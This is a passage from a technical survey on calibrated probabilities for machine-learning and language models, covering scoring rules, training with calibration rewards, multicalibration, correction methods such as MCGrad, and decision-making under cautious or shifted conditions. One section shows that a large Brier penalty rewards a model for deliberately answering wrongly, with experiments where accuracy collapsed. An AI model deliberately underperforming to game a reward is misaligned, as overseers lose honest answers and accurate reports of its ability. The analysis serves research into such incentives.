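$$R=\text{valid}(y)-\big(p-\text{valid}(y)\big)^2.$$

The reward is one point for being correct, minus the Brier score of the stated probability. As in Schervish's representation, averaging over users with different thresholds gives a proper score. Damani and colleagues had reached the same formula in 2025 by adding a correctness reward to a Brier penalty, a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

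The rescaling changes how much each threshold counts. The original rule gives much larger stakes to users with high thresholds, so averaging it over the same thresholds gives a reward of $p$ for a correct answer and $p+\log(1-p)$ for an error. For an error stated with 99% confidence, the penalty is 3.6 without the rescaling and 0.98 with it. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of rewards that weight the thresholds differently. Models trained with more weight on low thresholds were generally more overconfident, as expected, because those rewards penalize overconfidence less.

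The correctness reward is essential because a model trained with only the Brier score as its reward can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and assigning it a probability of zero. When Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with this reward, its accuracy fell almost to zero.

Even with a correctness reward, too large a Brier penalty can make it better for a model to answer wrongly on purpose. If the answer is correct with probability $q$ and the model reports $q$, the expected reward is $q-kq(1-q)$, where $k$ is the weight on the Brier penalty. For $k=1$ this equals $q^2$, which always rises with $q$. For $k=2$ it equals $2q^2-q$, which is negative for $q$ between 0 and 0.5, so an honest attempt earns less than a deliberate error stated with zero confidence, which earns 0.

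Tan and colleagues found this pattern on one set of questions with missing sources. Compared with training only for correctness, using $k=2$ lowered accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. Accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems and hardly changed on another. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging the rule of Kalai and colleagues over thresholds, with any non-negative weights, never creates an incentive to answer wrongly.

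### What the trained probabilities are worth

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with the averaged reward. They also tested a by-product of ordinary training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm they used. PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward, and this prediction can serve as a probability of being correct. The table shows results on SimpleQA and on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The calibration error is a smoothed version of expected calibration error that doesn't sort forecasts into bins.

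| Model | Calibration error, AIME | Accuracy, AIME | Calibration error, SimpleQA | Accuracy, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.330 | 59.0% | 0.821 | 6.2% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.223 | 70.5% | – | – |
| Critic's prediction | 0.070 | 70.2% | 0.665 | 3.1% |
| Stated probability, averaged reward | 0.032 | 75.5% | 0.459 | 5.8% |

The training almost eliminated the calibration error on mathematics without reducing accuracy. It also helped on factual questions, which weren't part of the training, and the stated probabilities transferred better than the critic's. But the model is still badly overconfident there, with a calibration error of 0.459 on answers that are right only 6% of the time. A pharmacist who trusted its probabilities would accept many wrong answers.

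He and colleagues compared RLEC with a model trained by RLCR, accepting the RLCR model's answer whenever its stated probability reached the threshold. The gain in this table is relative to never using an answer, measured in threshold users' units and averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. The shortfall is how far accuracy on accepted answers falls below the threshold on average, counting any excess as zero. Both figures pool the questions from all eight benchmarks.

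| Model size | Method | Shortfall | Users' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | RLCR | 0.090 | 0.235 |
| 4 billion | RLEC | 0.013 | 0.214 |
| 30 billion | RLCR | 0.025 | 0.236 |
| 30 billion | RLEC | 0.001 | 0.261 |

RLEC kept closer to the thresholds at both sizes, but users of the smaller model gained more from RLCR's probabilities. The two larger models had similar error rates when they answered the same share of questions, so RLEC's advantage there seems to come mainly from answering a more suitable number of questions, and less from choosing them better. Recalibrating the RLCR probabilities before applying the thresholds might have closed some of the gap, but He and colleagues didn't do this. The RLCR model also gave all its probabilities in tenths, so users with thresholds of 0.81 and 0.89 would always accept the same answers.

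### Checking answers with a separate score

Developers can also estimate the probability separately, without changing the answering model. Terven and colleagues trained a second version of Qwen3-14B to judge whether the original's answers were correct, using the log score on 8,000 answers to trivia questions. They compared this with an estimate that needs no second model, for which they asked the original model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "True". They recalibrated both estimates on 500 further questions and applied thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

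On new questions from the same trivia collection, the trained judge let through 30.9% of answers instead of 20.2%, and the error rate among them was 14.5% instead of 23.0%. On a different set, built from real search queries, 43% of the answers it let through were wrong, and users would have done slightly better by ignoring the model. The strict grading marked some correct answers as wrong, but correcting a sample by hand still didn't show a clear gain from using the model.

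Moon found the same dependence on familiar questions. With the recalibrated "True" probability, users with thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 would accept 46%, 17% and 4% of answers. At 0.5, using this probability was clearly better than asking the models to apply the threshold themselves. But when Moon calibrated the probability on one trivia collection and applied it to questions about less popular subjects, users with a threshold of 0.75 lost more than if they had never accepted an answer.

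### Probabilities inside long texts

A biography or a proof contains many claims, so one probability for the whole text is of little use. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band and colleagues defined a model as linguistically calibrated if readers can use its text to make calibrated forecasts about related questions. They first taught Llama 2 7B to write phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance". They then had a simulated reader answer questions using the text, and rewarded the model by scoring the reader's forecasts with a proper scoring rule.

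Wu and colleagues train a model to give a probability for each step of a mathematical solution, although in training they know only whether the final answer is correct. They tried two ways of combining the step probabilities into one that can be scored. Multiplying them lets a model seem calibrated overall while being overconfident about each step. For instance, ten steps at 80% give a product of 11%, which is reasonable for a wrong solution, but no single step is marked as doubtful. If the lowest probability is used instead, a wrong solution scores well only when at least one step has a low probability. With this method, the calibration error for individual steps was 0.258, compared with 0.311 for multiplication and 0.456 before training. Even 0.258 is much higher than the error for whole answers on easier problems.

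### What a high threshold costs in data

A high threshold makes learning harder even for a model that follows the rule perfectly. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) studies this for yes-or-no questions whose answers are given by a fixed but unknown function, without noise. Compared with a correct answer, an abstention loses 1 point and an error loses $1/(1-t)$, which is 10 at $t=0.9$. A learner that never abstains therefore needs roughly ten times as many examples at $t=0.9$ as at $t=0$ to keep its worst-case loss equally low.

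When $t$ is at most 0.5, abstaining doesn't reduce this worst-case loss, because one of the two answers always has at least an even chance of being right. When $t$ is above 0.5, abstaining reduces it by a factor of at most $1/(2(1-t))$, which is 2 at $t=0.75$ and 5 at $t=0.9$.

The possible reduction depends on the rules the learner has to consider. If the answer is "yes" above some unknown cut-off, the cut-off must lie between the highest past "no" and the lowest past "yes". The learner needs to abstain only in that gap, and the reduction is close to the maximum. If the answer is "yes" only inside an unknown interval, which may be tiny, the interval could lie between any two past examples, so the learner can't limit its doubt to a small region. With enough data, abstaining then helps by at most a constant factor, however high the threshold.

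Open-ended questions differ because the best guess can have far less than an even chance of being right, as with a stranger's birthday. Abstaining can therefore be better than answering even at thresholds well below 0.5.

### What the user can check

If the pharmacist states a threshold of 0.9, they see only answers and refusals. They can look up a sample of the answers and check that at least 90% are correct, but a model can pass this test while giving answers that fall below the threshold. For example, if 80 of 100 answers are certain to be correct and the other 20 each have a 50% chance, 90 will be correct on average, but the model should have withheld those 20.

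A stricter test is to ask the same questions at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9. If the model follows the rule, the answers it gives at 0.8 but withholds at 0.9 should be correct between 80% and 90% of the time. To check the refusals, the pharmacist has to ask again at a threshold of 0 and count how many of the withheld answers were right.

If the model gives probabilities, one run is enough. The pharmacist can record each probability and whether the answer was correct, then check calibration at every level and adjust the probabilities if necessary. They can also use the probabilities for decisions with more than two options, such as asking a colleague about answers between 70% and 90%. But the record is reliable only for similar questions, as the failures on unfamiliar trivia show.

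A stated threshold has an advantage over a probability attached to a finished answer because it can change the answer itself. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* asks the model for the most useful response whose probability of being correct is at least $t$. A model that is 20% sure of someone's exact date of birth but 95% sure of the decade could give the date to the quiz player and the decade to the pharmacist. The questions that He and colleagues used to train and test RLEC each had a single correct answer, so their results don't show whether a model can learn to match how specific its answer is to the threshold.

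## Does ordinary training already give these guarantees?

A company that trains a large network on the log score may not need the special methods. If such training already makes forecasts calibrated and multicalibrated, users can treat them as true probabilities, and few simple rules would do better for any user with a convex loss. Theorists have found conditions under which this happens, but experiments on trained models have given conflicting results about how often those conditions hold.

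### Calibration and the gain from remapping

Minimizing a proper score over a restricted family of models does not guarantee calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with logistic regression. In a medical version, half of all patients are sick. A blood test reading is equally likely to be anywhere between −3 and 1 for a healthy patient, and anywhere between −1 and 3 for a sick patient. The true risk of being sick is therefore 0 for readings below −1, 0.5 for readings between −1 and 1, and 1 for readings above 1.

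The logistic regression with the best expected log score predicts risks that rise from about 0.19 to 0.81 across the middle range, where the true risk is always 0.5. A user with a threshold of 0.3 leaves some of these patients untreated and loses 0.096 per patient. Changing the forecasts to 0.5 in the middle range and to 0 or 1 elsewhere would reduce this user's loss from 0.096 to 0.075 and the Brier score from 0.147 to 0.125.

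Logistic regression can't make this change because its forecasts must follow a single S-shaped curve. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping of its forecasts improves its expected score under a strictly proper rule. If a forecast value is miscalibrated, replacing it with the event's actual frequency among cases given that forecast improves the score. If every forecast value is calibrated, no remapping can improve the score because the rule is proper.

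Real networks are never perfectly calibrated, so the main theorem is an approximate version. Let $f(x)$ be the forecast, and let $\eta$ be a smooth adjustment, meaning that its values at two forecasts never differ by more than the forecasts themselves. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in the expected Brier score from changing every forecast $p$ to $p+\eta(p)$, as long as the results remain valid probabilities. The smooth calibration error is

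$$\text{smCE}=\sup_\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))\,\eta(f(x))\big],$$

where $\eta$ takes values between −1 and 1. The theorem states that

$$\text{smCE}^2\le\text{gap}\le2\,\text{smCE}.$$

So if no smooth remapping lowers the Brier score by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. To prove the left-hand inequality, take any $\eta$ and let $\beta$ be the expectation in the formula. Adding $\beta\eta$ to the forecasts lowers the expected Brier score by at least $\beta^2$. A similar result holds for the log score if the remapping acts on the log-odds, which a network converts to a probability in its last step.

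The link to neural networks is less rigorous. A network needs only a few extra layers to carry out a smooth remapping, so if developers have trained it until such layers would no longer help, it should be nearly calibrated. The theorem doesn't prove that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, reaches that point. The theorem also concerns the score on new cases rather than on the training data. Błasiok and colleagues think this explains why an earlier generation of image classifiers, which fitted small datasets almost perfectly, were poorly calibrated, while newer networks trained on massive datasets are often well calibrated.

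Users who act when a forecast crosses a threshold can still decide badly even if the smooth calibration error is tiny. In Roth and Shi's example, forecasts alternate between 0.49 and 0.51, and the error is only about 0.005, but a user with a threshold of 0.5 is wrong every time.

### Multicalibration from larger networks

A companion paper by many of the same researchers extends the argument to groups of cases. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, consider every test $c$ that a network with $k$ nodes can compute from a case and its forecast, with values between −1 and 1. The forecasts are multicalibrated with error $\gamma$ if

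$$\big|\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,f(x))\,(y-f(x))\big]\big|\le\gamma$$

for all these tests. Now take any $\alpha>0$. The theorem states that, for all but at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ network sizes, every network whose expected Brier score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best for its size is multicalibrated with error $\sqrt{\alpha+\varepsilon}$.

The proof again uses a calibration error to improve the score. If the calibration error on a test $c$ is $\beta$, adding $\beta c$ to the forecasts lowers the Brier score by at least $\beta^2$, and a network can do this with only $k+2$ more nodes. So if the error is larger than $\sqrt{\alpha+\varepsilon}$, either the network was not within $\varepsilon$ of the best score for its size, or $k+2$ more nodes would lower the best possible score by more than $\alpha$. Few sizes allow such a large improvement, because the best score starts at 1 or less and can't fall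 below zero.

If the tests have 100 nodes and the networks are exactly optimal, up to 10,200 sizes can be unlucky when the error limit is 0.1, and up to about a million when it is 0.01. Developers can avoid the unlucky sizes by adding a small penalty for each node to the training score.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a nearly optimal network, and doesn't show that any practical algorithm finds such a network. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that training alone ensures fairness. The guarantee is also weak for small groups. With an error of 0.01, the average forecast for a group containing 5% of patients could be off by 0.2. The guarantee doesn't cover groups that the model's inputs don't identify.

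### Correcting finished models

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, measured how much real models gain from correction after training. They used five tabular, two image and two text datasets, and defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups for each, such as Black women or product reviews containing the word "book". They compared ordinary training with two multicalibration algorithms and with simple methods such as isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve to the forecasts. On the tabular data alone, they ran the multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times with different settings.

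The table gives the smoothed calibration error in the worst group, followed by overall accuracy. The multicalibration column shows the original algorithm from 2018.

| Model and task | Ordinary training | Multicalibration | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, medical survey | 0.086, 86.4% | 0.104, 83.5% | 0.089, 86.4% |
| Naive Bayes, medical survey | 0.287, 71.4% | 0.104, 83.5% | 0.122, 83.1% |
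| DistilBERT, toxic comments | 0.060, 91.5% | 0.043, 91.5% | 0.032, 91.6% |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 0.094, 86.7% | 0.047, 84.8% | 0.078, 86.3% |

On most of the tabular data, correction did almost nothing for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. The exception was a dataset of mortgage applications, where it lowered the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07. For neural networks, it also lowered accuracy by about 2%, because the best correction used 40% of the data that could have trained the original model. Naive Bayes, decision trees and support vector machines, which are often poorly calibrated, usually improved much more, but isotonic regression often achieved most of that gain.

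A model can also lose information and still have a low calibration error. On the medical survey, the original multicalibration algorithm gave the same results for all six kinds of model, so it had apparently stopped using their forecasts. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 83% of people in this dataset belong to the more common class, so the corrected models, with an accuracy of 83.5%, were hardly better than giving everyone the same answer.

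Correction was more useful for large image and text models. The original multicalibration algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments, and on images of tissue samples it lowered a vision transformer's error from 0.07 to 0.02. Isotonic regression helped in four of the six. It did best on toxic comments, but on product reviews it reduced the error only a third as much as multicalibration did, probably because many of the errors there depended on the group as well as the forecast.

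The multicalibration algorithms were hard to use. The best settings differed between datasets, and reusing the training data for correction usually didn't help and sometimes did serious harm. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the way existing algorithms repeatedly round forecasts to a limited set of values. Models that start with larger errors have more to gain from multicalibration, as *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports for models trained on indirect or incomplete labels.

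### MCGrad at Meta

Tax and colleagues designed MCGrad to avoid these problems. It corrects a model's forecasts using boosted decision trees, a series of small trees that each reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. The trees take each case's features and current forecast as inputs, so they can find errors such as forecasts between 0.2 and 0.3 being too high for people over 60, without needing a list of groups. Each correction changes the forecasts and may create new errors, so MCGrad repeats the process until the log score on separate validation data stops improving.

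On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original algorithm. It also improved the log score by about 10%. Tax and colleagues conclude that Hansen and colleagues were wrong to call isotonic regression competitive and to expect a trade-off with accuracy.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Tax and colleagues started from logistic regression, which cannot remap its own forecasts, and did not compare MCGrad with boosted trees trained directly on the data. Some of the improvement may therefore come from replacing a linear model with a flexible one. They also measured errors relative to the random variation expected in calibrated forecasts, so an error of the same size scores ten times higher on a dataset with a hundred times as many cases. MCGrad's largest improvement, 93%, was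 on a dataset with 3.2 million cases, compared with only 3% on the medical survey, which had about 11,000.

Results from Meta's own products are stronger evidence because the original models there were often more flexible. On one platform, Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on live traffic against 27 boosted-tree models that already used Platt scaling, a simple two-parameter remapping. MCGrad was significantly better for 24 of them. For the four models with exact figures, the area under the precision-recall curve rose by 1% to 33%. This measure depends only on how a model ranks cases, and Platt scaling does not change the ranking, so MCGrad must have added useful information that the original models had missed.

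On a second platform, Tax and colleagues compared models with and without MCGrad in two periods. Negative changes are improvements. The last two rows show the change that a tenth of models exceeded.

| | First period, 120 models | Second period, 65 models |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a better log score | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| Median change in log score | −1.4% | −0.9% |
| Median change in expected calibration error | −54% | −58% |
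| Log score, worst tenth | +0.02% or more | +1.75% or more |
| Calibration error, worst tenth | +8% or more | +26% or more |

For the typical model, MCGrad halved the calibration error but improved the log score by only about 1%. These models had not used Platt scaling, so a simple remapping might have achieved part of the gain. Tax and colleagues examined some of the models that got worse and mostly found developer mistakes, such as training and test data from different populations.

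### Language models before and after reinforcement learning

Next-token training is a favourable case for the theory. It minimizes the log score, and it uses so much text that developers often train on each passage only once, so performance on the training text is close to performance on new text. When the next token is the letter of a multiple-choice answer, the log score is also a proper score for the probability of that answer. Błasiok and colleagues include language models among the networks with surprisingly good calibration, citing OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. In that report, after pretraining, GPT-4's probabilities for such answers were close to how often the answers were correct, but they were much less accurate after the later training that turned it into an assistant.

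Rewarding only correct answers can have this effect. Suppose answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B has a 30% chance, and the model chooses A with probability $\pi$. Because the log score is strictly proper, its expected value is lowest at $\pi=0.7$. If reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, the expected reward is

$$0.7\pi+0.3(1-\pi)=0.3+0.4\pi,$$

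which is highest at $\pi=1$. The best model for this reward always chooses A, and its choice probabilities no longer reveal its 30% chance of being wrong.

However, reinforcement learning doesn't always make calibration worse. In the mathematics experiments by Wu and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning reduced Qwen3-4B's calibration error by about as much as it raised accuracy, as would happen if an overconfident model became right more often while its confidence stayed the same. Adding the Brier score to the reward reduced the calibration error much further.

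Checking calibration by topic can still miss errors. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability that a model's answer is correct, then corrects the estimate within groups defined by the question's topic and the model's written reasoning. Among computer security exam questions with estimates between 0.7 and 0.8, grouping by reasoning showed that the estimates were too high for some groups and too low for others. Correcting for both topic and reasoning lowered the Brier score on new questions more than correcting for topic alone. The method needs labelled answers from the same subject area, which a developer may not have for every use of a general model.

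### Predicting a model's own loss

Another way to look for calibration errors is to train a second model to predict the first one's loss. If a model forecasts $p$, its own estimate of its Brier score is $p(1-p)$. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is actually

$$p(1-p)+(q-p)(1-2p).$$

The second term is zero if the forecast is correct. If the second model predicts the loss better than the first model's own estimate does, it must have found a pattern in the forecast errors. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding such a loss predictor is essentially equivalent to finding a failure of multicalibration.

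The model that uses laboratory test U gives half the patients a forecast of 0.2, which implies an expected Brier score of 0.16 for each. Suppose a hospital also has the results of test V and trains a loss predictor on both tests. For these patients, the loss predictor will learn to predict a loss of 0.04 for those V clears and about 0.173 for the others. The difference shows that V contains information missing from the forecasts. Gollakota and colleagues give a similar example of a hospital that buys a model for reading X-rays but also has its patients' medical histories.

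In experiments by Gollakota and colleagues, loss predictors had a larger advantage when the original model's multicalibration error was higher, and they also did better in groups with larger calibration errors. Developers can check for these errors by training a loss predictor with ordinary regression software. With the Brier score, this check misses errors at forecasts of 0.5, because the score there is 0.25 whatever the outcome. Gollakota and colleagues therefore suggest using several proper scores that miss errors at different forecasts.

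### A test on held-out cases

Developers can combine these ideas into a direct test of whether their users would benefit from corrected forecasts:

1. Set aside cases that the model has not seen in training, and split them into two halves.
2. Choose several plausible losses, such as those of users with thresholds of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.
3. On the first half, find the forecast cut-off that would have given each user the lowest loss. For a threshold user, any remapping that keeps forecasts in order amounts to choosing a new cut-off.
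4. On the second half, compare the user's loss at this cut-off with the loss at their own threshold.

In the blood-test example, the user with a threshold of 0.3 should act on forecasts above about 0.19. This would reduce their loss by 0.021 per patient, with a standard error of about 0.005 if the second half contains 1,000 patients. A user with a threshold of 0.5 would see no reduction, because both actions have the same expected loss throughout the middle range, so developers who tested only accuracy would miss the problem.

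Measuring users' losses is more informative than measuring calibration alone. Casacuberta and colleagues showed that forecasts can be badly calibrated and still lead users to good actions. If the test finds a gain, isotonic regression is a simple repair to try before a more complex method.

The next step is to repeat the test with corrections that use features as well as forecasts, for example by training boosted trees on the first half. The model that uses test U would pass the cut-off test because its forecasts are calibrated, but trees that also used the results of test V would show that the cream hospital could still gain.

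If none of these corrections helps, the remaining loss may be unavoidable, or it may come from patterns too complex for the tests to find. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that a high squared error does not show which is true. Developers can look for missed patterns by training a larger model on the same data and comparing the two models' losses for the same users.

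## Cautious users, unreliable forecasts and changed conditions

Most guarantees for users with unknown losses assume that users want the lowest average loss, that they act as if the forecast were correct, that their cases resemble the training data, and that their actions don't change the outcome. Any of these assumptions can fail in practice. Researchers have worked out what users can still rely on when each one fails, and their results suggest what developers should publish with the forecast.

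### Users who want a guarantee

A hospital that treats thousands of patients can accept some bad results if the average is good, but a patient who decides only once may care more about limiting how bad the result could be. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) studies users who want the highest payoff they can guarantee with probability $1-\alpha$, known in finance as value at risk.

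Suppose a lesion is a mole with probability 0.8, a carcinoma with probability 0.1 and a melanoma with probability 0.1. A clinic can leave it alone, prescribe a cream or operate. The last two columns give the lowest limit that the loss has the stated probability of staying within.

| Action | Loss if mole | If carcinoma | If melanoma | Expected loss | Limit, 90% | Limit, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
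| Leave alone | 0 | 10 | 20 | 3.0 | 10 | 20 |
| Cream | 3 | 1 | 20 | 4.5 | 3 | 20 |
| Surgery | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6 |

A user who plays the best response to the forecast should leave the lesion alone. A user with $\alpha=0.1$ should choose the cream, and one with $\alpha=0.05$ should choose surgery, although all three have the same forecast and the same losses.

A cautious user can find the right action from a prediction set, a list of outcomes that contains the true one with at least a stated probability. The set of mole and carcinoma has a probability of 0.9. Within it, the worst loss is 10 for leaving the lesion alone, 3 for the cream and 6 for surgery, so the user picks the cream and loses at most 3 whenever the outcome is in the set.

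Simeone gives a short proof that a well-chosen set of outcomes is always enough. The set contains every outcome for which the best cautious action's loss is within the guaranteed limit. Its total probability is at least $1-\alpha$, and choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss over these outcomes gives the same guarantee.

But the best set depends on the user's losses. The set of mole and melanoma also has a probability of 0.9, but with that set the clinic would operate and could only guarantee a loss of at most 6. Another clinic might have a melanoma drug instead of the cream, with losses of 3 for a mole, 20 for a carcinoma and 1 for a melanoma. This clinic can guarantee a loss of at most 3 with the second set, but only 6 with the first. A company that publishes a single 90% set can't give both clinics their best guarantee.

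Kiyani and colleagues therefore build the sets for a known user. Their method treats a model's probabilities as true and calculates candidate sets from the user's payoffs. It then uses past cases with known outcomes to adjust one number, which controls how much payoff the method gives up to make the sets more likely to contain the outcome. The resulting guarantee holds as long as new cases are exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that their order carries no information. It holds even if the model is poor, although the guaranteed payoffs are then worse.

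But the guarantee is an average over patients. Suppose half of all patients have the forecast in the table and the other half certainly have a mole. Leaving everybody alone gives 90% of patients a loss of 0, which meets the target for $\alpha=0.1$, even though only 80% of the first group have a loss of 0. Kiyani and colleagues note that the theory can be extended to make the guarantee hold within each of several specified groups.

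They tested the method on chest X-rays showing normal lungs, pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity. The possible actions were no action, antibiotics, quarantine and further testing. Choosing the action with the highest expected payoff under recalibrated forecasts gave the highest average payoff, but it led to no action for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. The cautious method with $\alpha=0.02$ reduced this share to less than 10% and lowered the average payoff by less than 5%. In a test on film recommendations, the method with $\alpha=0.05$ made 75% fewer recommendations of films that users disliked and lowered the average payoff by 15%.

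The X-ray result partly reflects weak forecasts. With the payoffs in the experiment, taking no action can be better than further testing only if the probability of normal lungs is above about 54%. The forecasts must therefore have given most COVID-19 patients a better than even chance of having normal lungs. A better classifier might have prevented many of the same mistakes.

Value at risk also limits only how often large losses occur. In the lesion example, the user who chooses the cream still loses 20 in the remaining 10% of cases. Simeone suggests that users who care about the severity of failures use the expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst share $\alpha$ of cases. At $\alpha=0.1$ this is 20 for both the cream and leaving the lesion alone, but 6 for surgery.

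For cautious users, developers should publish the full forecast instead of one prediction set, and should also publish forecasts and outcomes for a sample of held-out cases. Each user could then run the last adjustment with their own losses and $\alpha$. Kiyani and colleagues left open whether developers could guarantee good results to many risk-averse users without knowing their losses.

### Users who doubt the forecast

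The cautious clinic still took the three probabilities as given. Suppose they are only the observed frequencies among $n$ earlier patients with identical features. Simeone gives a limit on how far such frequencies can be from the truth. With probability $1-\delta$, one can reach the true probabilities by moving at most

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{k\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the probability from some outcomes to others, where $k$ is the number of outcomes. For three outcomes and $\delta=0.05$, $r$ is about 0.16 with 100 earlier patients and 0.05 with 1,000.

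A user who wants protection from estimation errors assumes that the error is as harmful as possible. When evaluating the option of leaving the lesion alone, the user therefore shifts probability from mole to melanoma. With 100 earlier patients, the expected loss could be as high as $3+0.16\times20=6.2$, so surgery is safer. With 1,000, it could be no higher than about 4, and leaving the lesion alone is the best choice again. The number of similar past cases used to make a forecast is therefore worth publishing too.

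Large models rarely have such counts, but their developers may be able to guarantee some form of calibration. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, ask how a user should act when this guarantee is incomplete. In their approach, the user considers all the true probabilities consistent with the guarantee and picks the decision rule with the highest worst-case expected payoff.

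For example, suppose half of all patients get a forecast of 0.05 and the other half get 0.35, and the company guarantees only that the overall average of 0.2 is correct. The cream hospital, whose threshold is 0.1, would normally treat only the second group. If the forecasts are right, it loses 0.055 per patient. But the guarantee also allows disease rates of 0.4 in the first group and 0 in the second, in which case the hospital would lose 0.23 per patient. If it treats everyone, it loses 0.08 per patient in either case, so treating everyone is the robust choice.

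If the guarantee includes decision calibration for the user, the robust choice is to best-respond to the forecasts. The forecasts are then right on average both among the patients the hospital would treat and among those it would not, so the hospital's average loss from best-responding is the same under all the true probabilities that the guarantee allows. The guarantee allows the forecasts to be exactly right, and in that case no other rule has a lower expected loss, so no other rule can have a lower worst-case loss.

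This adds to the known benefits of decision calibration, which only ruled out gains from replacing one action with another whenever the user takes it. A company can offer the stronger guarantee to many users at once by including each user's checks. However, the theorem requires the checks to hold exactly, and recalibration in practice leaves some error.

Ordinary training already provides some partial guarantees. If a network has a linear last layer and developers fully train it on squared error, its forecast errors average to zero when weighted by the forecasts. Kiyani and colleagues used this property to derive cautious rules for two tasks, setting capacity for a bike-sharing service and deciding how much to invest in Californian housing. The table gives average payoffs on ordinary test data and under the conditions, among those this guarantee allows, that are worst for a user who trusts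 the forecasts.

| Task and conditions | Trusting the forecast | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bikes, ordinary | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bikes, worst case | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Housing, ordinary | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Housing, worst case | 0.155 | 0.166 |

The differences are small in both directions. If these were the only two possible conditions, the cautious rule would have the higher average payoff only when the probability of the worst case was above 37% for bikes and above 45% for housing. The researchers constructed the worst cases, so the experiment doesn't show how often such conditions occur. To choose between the two rules, users would need developers to list the calibration checks the forecasts passed, and by what margin.

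### Forecasts that are safe for some uses

Assuming the worst can also make information seem harmful. Suppose a clinic knows that 10% of lesions are cancers and learns which of two towns each patient comes from, but doesn't know how the towns differ. If either town might be very small, its cancer rate could be anything from 0 to 1. A user who considers every possibility seems to know less after learning the town, an effect statisticians call dilation.

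*Safe Probability* (Grünwald, 2016) suggests that the clinic can often ignore the town and use 10% for everyone. It calls a distribution safe for a given use if predictions based on it turn out as well, on average, as expected if the distribution were true. A wrong distribution can still be safe for some uses.

Suppose every patient is forecast a 10% chance of cancer. Half of the patients come from each of two towns, and all the cancers are in the second, where the rate is 20%. If the loss from a missed cancer is 2 in both towns, a clinic that treats nobody expects to lose 0.2 per patient, and it does. If the loss is 1 in the first town and 3 in the second, which is further from a hospital, the clinic still expects to lose 0.2 per patient but actually loses 0.3. The forecast is therefore safe for the first loss function but not the second. This matches Höltgen's condition that, among cases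 with the same loss, forecasts must add up to the number of events that occur.

Grünwald arranges kinds of safety in a hierarchy. Distributions that are correct for each individual case are at the top, those that get only an overall average right are near the bottom, and calibrated ones are in between. He imagines every statistical analysis coming with a "safety statement" that lists the conclusions it can support and in what sense. The statement would cover, for example, whether a forecast is calibrated and whether it works for a different population. He admits that his formal theory is too complicated for this to happen soon.

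A company could still write a simple version for its lesion model. The company might state that expected losses are accurate on average for any clinic whose losses are the same for all patients, but that nobody has checked them for clinics whose losses vary with a patient's age or distance from the clinic. A rural hospital that read this would know to test the model before relying on it.

### New populations

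The mix of patients can also change. Suppose half of the training patients were young, with a disease risk of 0.1, and half were old, with a risk of 0.5. A model that forecasts 0.3 for everyone is calibrated on this population. At a clinic where 80% of patients are old, the actual rate is 0.42.

The usual remedy is propensity score reweighting, which gives more weight to training cases that are more common in the new population. Here, old patients get a weight of $0.8/0.5=1.6$ and young patients get $0.2/0.5=0.4$. Analysts have to estimate new weights for each population. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, show how to avoid this with one predictor. If $w(x)$ is the weight for a patient with features $x$, then

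$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{training}}\big[w(x)\,(y-p(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[y-p(x)\big].$$

In the example, the left side is $0.5\times1.6\times0.2-0.5\times0.4\times0.2=0.12$, which is the gap between 0.42 and 0.3. If developers make the left side nearly zero for every set of weights in a class, the average forecast will be nearly correct in every population those weights describe, including ones the developers have never seen. This condition is multiaccuracy, with weights in place of benchmark rules. The guarantee weakens if no weights in the class fit the new population well.

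Kim and colleagues tested this by using one American health survey to estimate 15-year death rates in another. The table gives the size of the error in percentage points.

| Group | Actual death rate | First survey's average | Reweighting | Random forest | Forest with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.6% | 10.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Aged 18–24 | 2.2% | 1.6 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
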